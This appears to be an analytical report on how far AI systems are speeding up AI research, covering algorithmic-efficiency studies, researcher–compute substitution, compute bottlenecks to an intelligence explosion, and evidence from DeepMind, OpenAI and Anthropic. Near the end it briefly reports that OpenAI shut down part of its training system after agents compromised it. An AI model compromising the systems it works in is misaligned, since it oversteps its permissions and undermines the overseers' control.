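For language models, researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by how much computing a training method needs to predict unseen text to a fixed standard. The Epoch AI study that found this amount halving every eight months estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. It inferred this from the results of hundreds of models, so it does not show which improvements produced the gain.

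Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed later refinements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing the model then needed. Most refinements gave less than a twofold gain in efficiency. The team also compared the full design with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. All the tested improvements together, including the switch to the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding other researchers' estimates for improvements that the team did not test raised the total to about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

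The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the amount of computing, which explains most of the difference. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to larger training runs and estimated that the LSTM would need 77 times as much computing at the scale of 2017 runs and 352 times as much at the scale of 2023 runs.

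Developers had mostly used extra computing to build bigger models, but in 2022 researchers showed that they should increase the amount of training text equally fast. At the scale of 2023, this change gave a further 3.7-fold gain, and all the other improvements gave about 2.6-fold. Multiplied by the gain from the transformer, these make a total of roughly 3,400-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the switch to the transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the total. Adding the change in training text, whose benefit also depends on scale, brings the share to 88 per cent.

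These shares are extrapolated far beyond the experiments. The largest transformer tested had about 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which is tiny by commercial standards. A small error in the trend would become a large one at the scale of 2023, although the two changes still made up most of the gain when the team varied the difference between the trends by 25 per cent. Developers have also spent much less time learning how to train large LSTMs than large transformers. The study stops in 2023 and covers only pretraining.

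If the result holds, some of what looks like software progress came from buying computers. Suppose a company adopted the transformer in 2017, stopped research and trained a bigger model every year. Its models would seem to become more efficient each year compared with LSTMs trained with the same computing power. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that a current type of transformer gains about 63 per cent in efficiency a year compared with LSTMs, but nothing compared with a standard transformer. This strengthens the case that existing estimates of r are too high.

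Cunningham and colleagues are more optimistic. They suggest that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because their companies expected ever larger training runs. If computing power stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as some university laboratories already do.

### Whether small experiments can find large gains

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, argued that researchers usually can't use small experiments to find ideas that work best at large scale. If they could, the ideas' dependence on scale would matter less for hiring. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago reviewed how several families of language models had changed since about 2017, and tested some of the changes on a small version of GPT-2. Three refinements that help at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold.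 The advances that help mainly at large scale, above all the transformer, gave 10-fold to 50-fold or more. Josephson concluded that the biggest advances took a lot of computing to develop and confirm, and that small tests can make such ideas look useless.

The team's experiments provide little support for that conclusion. They tested only one advance that depends on scale, multi-query attention. That method is designed to save memory when a finished model runs, but the team measured whether it improved training.

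The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also replied that researchers had found the transformer, multi-query attention and a third major advance with very small experiments. A modern chip could run each in about an hour, using roughly a ten-millionth of the computing of the largest training runs of 2025. An idea that helps most at large scale can therefore take little computing to discover, if researchers can predict from small tests how it will behave in larger ones. They sometimes can, as when OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the computing. Greenblatt accepted that companies' newer, unpublished methods may be harder to predict.

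The Chinese company DeepSeek shows that good ideas can save a lot of computing. It trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 took about 30.8 million on more powerful chips. But these figures cover only the final training runs, not the experiments that led to them.

### What salaries and computing prices reveal

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers and computing replace each other. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method assumes that companies keep costs down by using more of whichever input becomes relatively cheaper. The size of the switch then gives σ, the elasticity of substitution:

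ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how much companies increase research computing per staff member when average pay rises relative to the price of computing. If σ were 1, doubling pay relative to the price of computing would lead companies to double computing per person. The estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, companies would use about six times as much computing per person, so staff and computing would be good substitutes.

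However, the amount of computing may matter less than the number of large experiments it allows. As companies train bigger models, they may need bigger experiments to find out what works. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated a second model, in which they measured research computing by the number of runs it would allow at the size of the company's largest models. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. An elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

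The two models lead to different conclusions about the same spending. Over the period, computing's share of research spending rose relative to pay. One model uses the price of a given amount of computing, which fell steeply, so the larger share means companies were replacing other things with computing. The other uses the price of an experiment the size of the largest training runs, which rose because those runs grew so quickly. Companies spent a larger share on computing even as these experiments became more expensive, so they probably can't do without it.

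The data are too weak to settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu's only source on research computing was a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year implies that research used several times as much computing as the final training runs. An incorrect ratio would not matter if the true one were constant, but nobody knows whether it was. Applying one ratio throughout also means that the number of large experiments never changes in the data, so there is no real information about one of the second model's two inputs.

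The pay and price data are uncertain too. Much of the pay data came from job advertisements and salary websites, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. For computing prices, Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each company was renting. When they calculated these prices differently, the first estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1.

Even perfect price data might not show how easily computing power can replace researchers. Companies bought more computing power largely because bigger models worked better, and might have done so whatever researchers cost. If researchers also learned to make better use of computing power, both their pay and their computing budgets would rise, which would look like substitution. Whitfill and Wu tried to avoid this problem by using local pay for skilled workers instead of AI companies' own pay, but the two models still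 gave different estimates, 2.77 and 0.13.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies could randomly vary how many researchers and how much computing power each team gets. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### When software does the research

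The balance between researchers and computing matters even more if AI systems take over the research. Suppose they did all of it, on a fixed stock of computers, c. Software that is twice as efficient would let the same computers do twice as much research, so research effort I would equal c × A. The law of motion for ideas would then become:

growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

Doubling A doubles research effort, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes further gains harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ is greater than β, meaning r is above 1, progress speeds up. If r is below 1, progress slows down, even though better software keeps adding to research effort.

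With the values for Stockfish (λ = 0.392, β = 0.476), each doubling of efficiency would take about 6 per cent longer than the one before. With the averages that Chan and colleagues used from three fields of AI (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01), each doubling would take 24 per cent less time than the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

In this calculation, A should measure how efficiently a finished model runs, because that determines how much research the same computers can do. As Epoch AI points out, existing estimates often measure other things, such as the computing needed for training.

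Research is also only partly automated so far. For this case, Cunningham and colleagues used Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, on which doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, progress speeds itself up when each extra point raises research productivity by at least about 15 per cent, since 4.5 such gains roughly double it. They calculated a gain of about 9 per cent per point since early 2025. That figure relies on Anthropic staff's reports of working four times as fast, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising.

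### How computing could limit the pace

If AI researchers also need computing for experiments, better software increases research effort less than proportionally. With an elasticity of substitution of 1 between research labour and computing, and the two-thirds weight on computing that Ho and Whitfill used for OpenAI, progress would speed itself up only if r exceeded 3, which is well above their central estimates.

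If the elasticity is below 1, there is a hard limit on how much extra research labour can speed up software progress. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, explored this in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) with the same kind of formula that Demirer and colleagues used for the stages between writing code and releasing it. In his version, research labour, human or AI, grows while computing power stays at today's level. Researchers at Epoch AI had cited an elasticity of about 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing, which makes the formula's exponent ρ about −0.4. With equal weights, software progress could never exceed 0.5^(1/−0.4), or about 5.7, times today's pace, however many AI researchers a company had. It would eventually slow from that pace, because gains also become harder to find.

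The table shows the pace of progress for different values of ρ, with equal weights and today's pace as 1.

| ρ | Elasticity (σ) | Twice the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 1.37 | 3.3 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.41 | 7.7 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 10.0 | no limit |

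### Reasons to doubt the limit

Davidson doubts that elasticity estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research. They typically come from places where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour by thousands or more. They also reflect the period soon after the ratio changes. Over longer periods, firms reorganise their work to suit the inputs they have, and the elasticity seems closer to 1. AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks.

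The factory data also cover only the number of workers, but AI researchers could become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone on a team were as good as its best member instead of its typical one. The median answer was six times.

Better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same computers. This would not help if the only useful experiments were nearly as large as the largest models. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of computing power, but algorithmic progress has not slowed. Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken this reply. If much of the measured progress came from using the transformer at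 larger and larger scales, it could have continued even if a shortage of large experiments was holding back new discoveries.

Davidson also thinks a limit below ten times today's pace is implausible, because unlimited researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and make every part of the system more efficient. Some routes to better AI may need few large experiments, and only one such route has to work. Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which would put the limit at about 32 times today's pace or higher. Even so, Davidson gives only a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times more computing power for training within a year.

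Greenblatt pointed out a deeper problem with the formula: its limit depends on the starting point. In a world with all of today's computers but only one slow researcher, the formula with equal weights and ρ at −0.4 would imply that no number of extra researchers could make progress more than about six times as fast. That is clearly wrong, so the sixfold limit is only as reliable as the assumption that researchers and computing have equal weight today.

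### What this means for hiring researchers today

If Whitfill and Wu's first estimate is right, a company short of chips can largely make up for the shortage by hiring researchers, but if the second is right, hiring them would add almost nothing until the company can run more large experiments.

The choice between the two models affects which input seems to have become scarcer in recent years. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI imply that computing per employee grew about 1.6-fold a year between 2022 and 2025, so people were becoming the scarcer input. But the computing used to train leading models grew about fivefold a year, faster than OpenAI's total computing. The number of experiments OpenAI could run at the size of those training runs therefore fell by roughly a quarter each year, and the number per employee fell by about two thirds. If progress depends on experiments of that size,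 computing was becoming the scarcer input.

Between these extremes, the value of hiring depends little on how severe the bottleneck is. In the table, doubling research labour speeds up progress by 33 to 41 per cent for every value of ρ. If labour has only a third of the weight, the gain is 20 to 26 per cent. These figures ignore duplicated work, which would reduce them. The bottleneck makes a big difference only when labour grows a hundredfold or more, which a company might achieve with AI researchers but not by hiring people. So someone can expect a shortage of computing power to prevent runaway progress and still think that hiring more researchers now is worthwhile.

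If computing power is scarce, a researcher's judgement about which experiments to run becomes more valuable, because a poor experiment uses computing power that could have gone to a better one. That favours hiring a few excellent researchers over many average ones.

Computing power limits researchers outside the large companies more tightly. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress has made very small training runs only about 20 times more efficient, compared with thousands of times for the largest. Training more researchers at universities would therefore help leading models only if ideas that work in small experiments also work at large scale, as the transformer did.

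## AI laboratories whose own models write their code

The companies that develop coding agents provide the strongest test so far of whether tools can do the work of skilled programmers. They have the most capable agents, sometimes months before anyone else, and they measure how quickly their own software improves. New evidence about Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic appeared in the autumn of 2026. AI does much of the coding at all three, but estimates of how much it has sped up their progress range from no clear change to a doubling or more. The companies judge progress mainly by what their models can do, so most of the figures reflect both better software and more computing power.

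### Google DeepMind's code and its pace

In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report on a new model, Google DeepMind concluded that AI had automated parts of its research but had not significantly accelerated it overall. According to a Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the company's production code, but staff handed only 11.9 per cent of pull requests entirely to an agent in September, up from 7.5 per cent in April.

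These two figures are compatible because one is a share of code and the other is a share of whole changes. If an agent wrote 75 lines of every 100-line pull request and a person wrote the other 25, AI would have written three quarters of the code without completing any change on its own. The 88 per cent also includes changes that took very different amounts of human work, from correcting one name to rewriting half the change.

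DeepMind tracks the progress of its Gemini models with an index of 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 points a month afterwards. That is 30 per cent faster, but the difference is not statistically significant, and half a year is a short time to detect a change. The result is compatible with AI having had no effect and with a speed-up that would matter a great deal over several years. Argon scored above the earlier trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing.

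The report also drew on a survey of 12 senior staff. People still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training had gone wrong.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads DeepMind, gave a more optimistic account in November. According to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026), he attributed the company's faster model development to advances in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to develop their successors. Mint reports no figure for the effect. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had already said in October that Gemini models were helping to create the next Gemini, at about the time DeepMind reported no significant acceleration. The executives were probably describing AI's part in the work, while the October report tried to measure its effect on the pace. AI's contribution may also have grown since that report,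 because Google has released newer models.

### How AI can write most of the code and change little

The economist Benjamin Jones has developed a model of AI in research that helps to explain this gap. In the model, the effect of AI depends on the share of research tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold back the whole. A simple formula with these three quantities is:

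speed-up = [(1 − s) + s × k^(σ − 1)]^(1/(σ − 1))

As in Amdahl's law, s is the share of research time that goes into the tasks AI helps with, and k is how many times faster AI makes them. σ is the elasticity of substitution between those tasks and the rest. The formula assumes that researchers spend the time they save on whichever tasks need it. The formula becomes Amdahl's law if σ is 0, and the speed-up approaches k^s as σ approaches 1.

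| Share of work AI helps with | Speed at that work | Speed-up if σ = 0 | Speed-up if σ = 0.5 | Speed-up if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 times | 1.11 | 1.13 | 1.15 |
| 20% | 10 times | 1.22 | 1.34 | 1.58 |
| 50% | 10 times | 1.82 | 2.31 | 3.16 |
| 80% | 10 times | 3.57 | 4.87 | 6.31 |

If writing code takes 20 per cent of a researcher's time, and AI only doubles the speed of that work because people still have to correct most changes, research would go 11 to 15 per cent faster, whatever share of the code AI writes. DeepMind's index could not confirm a rise of 30 per cent, so it would almost certainly not detect a rise of 11 per cent. Limited computing power for experiments would reduce the gain further.

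The table also shows why the pace could change quickly later. If AI made the same 20 per cent of the work infinitely fast and σ were 0, research would go only 1.25 times as fast. Extending a tenfold gain from 20 to 50 per cent of the work raises the speed-up from 1.22 to 1.82. The share of lines that AI writes therefore matters less than whether it has started to design experiments and diagnose failures.

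Across Google, AI's share of new code rose from 25 per cent in October 2024 to 50 per cent by the autumn of 2025 and then to 75 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. In the model, much of that increase could come from one kind of task.

### OpenAI's record of agent work

OpenAI has published more detail about which tasks its agents do. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company reported that the total running time of agents in its research organisation had exceeded the working time of its people since June. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

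This figure measures activity, so an agent that works for eight hours on a failed idea counts as much as one that finds a useful improvement. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind such measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time. It also found that the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since its records began in January 2025, but its computing power had also grown significantly.

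The company sorted the agents' output by stage of research, from deciding what to work on to reporting the results. Output grew at every stage between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. Technical help and monitoring of training runs grew considerably after that, and high-level planning remained a tiny part of the output.

A follow-up report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents succeeded by themselves. From March to October, their success rate doubled from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and rose from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code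 for running finished models.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40 per cent of their team's headcount and 30 per cent of its computing power. Taken literally, the first answer means that six people with agents are worth as much as ten without them.

The effect on the pace of research would be smaller, because research also needs computing. With Ho and Whitfill's weights (a third for staff, two thirds for computing) and an elasticity of 1, losing 40 per cent of staff would cut research effort by 16 per cent, and losing 30 per cent of computing would cut it by 21 per cent. By this calculation, the agents add between 19 and 27 per cent to research effort, a little below the rise in DeepMind's index. The survey is weak evidence, since researchers were guessing about a hypothetical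 trade, and the developers in METR's first trial misjudged whether AI was helping them.

The agents are also expensive. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of computing a day in October, four times as much as in mid-August. Over 250 working days, that would come to $600,000. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower, but a university or small company that paid list prices might find it cheaper to hire another person.

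### What falling pretraining loss measures

Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the main measure OpenAI uses to track the quality of its models before later training. Researchers run a model on text that was not in its training data and record the probability, p, that it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln(p). A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50 per cent would have a loss of 0.69. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37 per cent, and a loss of 0.76 to about 47 per cent.

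Small differences in loss can matter a lot. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that groundbreaking results in mathematics began appearing once the company had a model with a loss of about 0.76.

METR calculates that this loss has fallen seven times as fast since early 2026 as in the previous years, which suggests a far larger acceleration than DeepMind's index does. But most of the acceleration probably has causes other than AI labour. It began early in the year, when the median OpenAI researcher still made only modest use of coding agents. OpenAI attributes only a smaller part of it to automation, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

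The slow baseline also exaggerates the acceleration. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The models became much more capable in that period, mainly through later stages of training and learning to reason at length before answering. Reasoning doesn't lower the loss, so this measure didn't reflect that progress. OpenAI may have moved some effort back to pretraining, which would make the loss fall faster even if the overall pace of research stayed the same.

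The numbers may also be less comparable than they look. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer on average, each is harder to predict, so unless OpenAI corrected for this, the newer models would look worse than they are and the baseline would seem even slower. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text.

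Another problem could make the acceleration look too small. No model can predict text perfectly, so the loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows its value. Suppose each doubling of computing closes about 7 per cent of the gap between the loss and the floor. If the floor is 0.5, a fall from 0.91 to 0.80 matches the gain from about 23 times as much computing. If the floor is 0.6, it matches the gain from about 80 times as much. A given fall in loss is also a larger gain when the model is closer to the floor. The sevenfold figure therefore does not mean that algorithmic efficiency is improving seven times as fast.

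### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The strongest evidence of a speed-up from AI comes from Anthropic. METR examined the company's internal data from August to October 2026 and interviewed its staff. According to Infobae, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times.

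This estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index, which combines models' scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this share was very uncertain. If the pace has doubled, that share would mean AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

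The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training was not the cause of the speedup. Other possible causes remain, such as more staff, more computing for experiments, or an important idea that happened to arrive that year. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of AI capabilities had sped up once before, when developers introduced models that reason at length. Those models were themselves an innovation, so a company's progress can speed up sharply without AI doing the research.

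Outsiders cannot check how METR divided the credit because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would also help competitors go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know exactly how much.

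The result also depends on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's released models alone could fit a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate. Including the unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend and raises the estimate from 1.7 times, the figure Anthropic gave when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9 times.

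METR thought the index could exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Data from real work support this concern. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete with 80 per cent reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on benchmarks implied. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the present pace look faster.

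The table brings together the published speed-ups, which measure different things.

| Company | Speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.3, not clearly above 1 | Growth of an index of 92 tests before and after 1 April 2026 |
| Anthropic, as of Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 | The company's estimate in the report published with the model |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Growth of a benchmark index before and after October 2025, with unreleased models |
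| Anthropic, October 2026 | about 2 (1.3 to 3) | METR's judgement from the index, internal data and interviews |
| OpenAI | about 7 | Yearly fall in pretraining loss before and after early 2026 |
| Anthropic staff | up to 12 | Informal polls about people's own work |

DeepMind's and Anthropic's results are closer than the companies' conclusions suggest. DeepMind's central figure of 1.3 is the low end of METR's range for Anthropic. Some of the remaining difference may be real, since the companies have different agents, staff and computing resources.

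The answers from Anthropic's staff are less reliable. The gains they reported had doubled within a few months, since staff began using Claude Mythos 5. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey at the company for its small sample, wording and coarse questions. Even if the twelvefold gain were right, the company's overall gain could be much smaller. If AI makes people 12 times as fast at the tasks it helps with, an overall speed-up of 1.8 in the formula above would mean that those tasks make up between 24 per cent (with σ at 1) and 48 per cent (with σ at 0) of the research work.

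### Data that would separate tools from people

CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a 2025 workshop, describes a disagreement among experts about the use of AI in research. Some see it as a sign that fully automated research is coming, and others as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Data on s, the share of the work that AI does, would help to settle this. OpenAI's breakdown by stage helps somewhat, but it measures the text that agents produce, not the hours that researchers spend. Comparing those hours at each stage before and after agents arrived would show where people are still needed.

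Faster progress in models' abilities is less useful evidence by itself. METR points out that it appears only after a company has built the better model, and that researchers must also estimate how much of it came from human work and computing. Companies could publish quarterly figures for their human work and computing without revealing their methods.

METR has also proposed comparing agents with people using an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The budget includes labour, computing and the cost of running the agent. Below the horizon the agent would achieve more, and above it the person would. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun with up to $10,000 each, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about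 1 and 1.5 per cent faster respectively.

At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for people, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of work. These agents could therefore compete with a skilled person on improvements that take the person up to about three days to find, but not on ones that take longer. This comparison is rough because METR's estimate of the human cost is very uncertain. The agents also started from a program that people had already improved 78 times, and those people had probably already found the easy gains. Newer models may do much better.

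An experiment inside a laboratory would be more convincing. A company could withhold its newest agents from randomly chosen teams for a few weeks and compare how much each team improved the company's models per unit of computing. METR's second trial had problems because volunteers could refuse to work without AI, but an employer can decide which tools its teams use.

OpenAI has shown that it can interrupt its research for a strong enough reason. In July 2026 it shut down part of its training system after agents had compromised it, and in August it restricted work on its Astra model. The computing allocated to Astra fell by 59 per cent the following week, but researchers moved most of it to other models, so the total hardly changed. Teams that lost their agents in an experiment might similarly switch to work that needs them less, which would make the agents look less important than they are.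 The experiment would also slow the teams' work, by as much as losing 40 per cent of their people if OpenAI's researchers are right.
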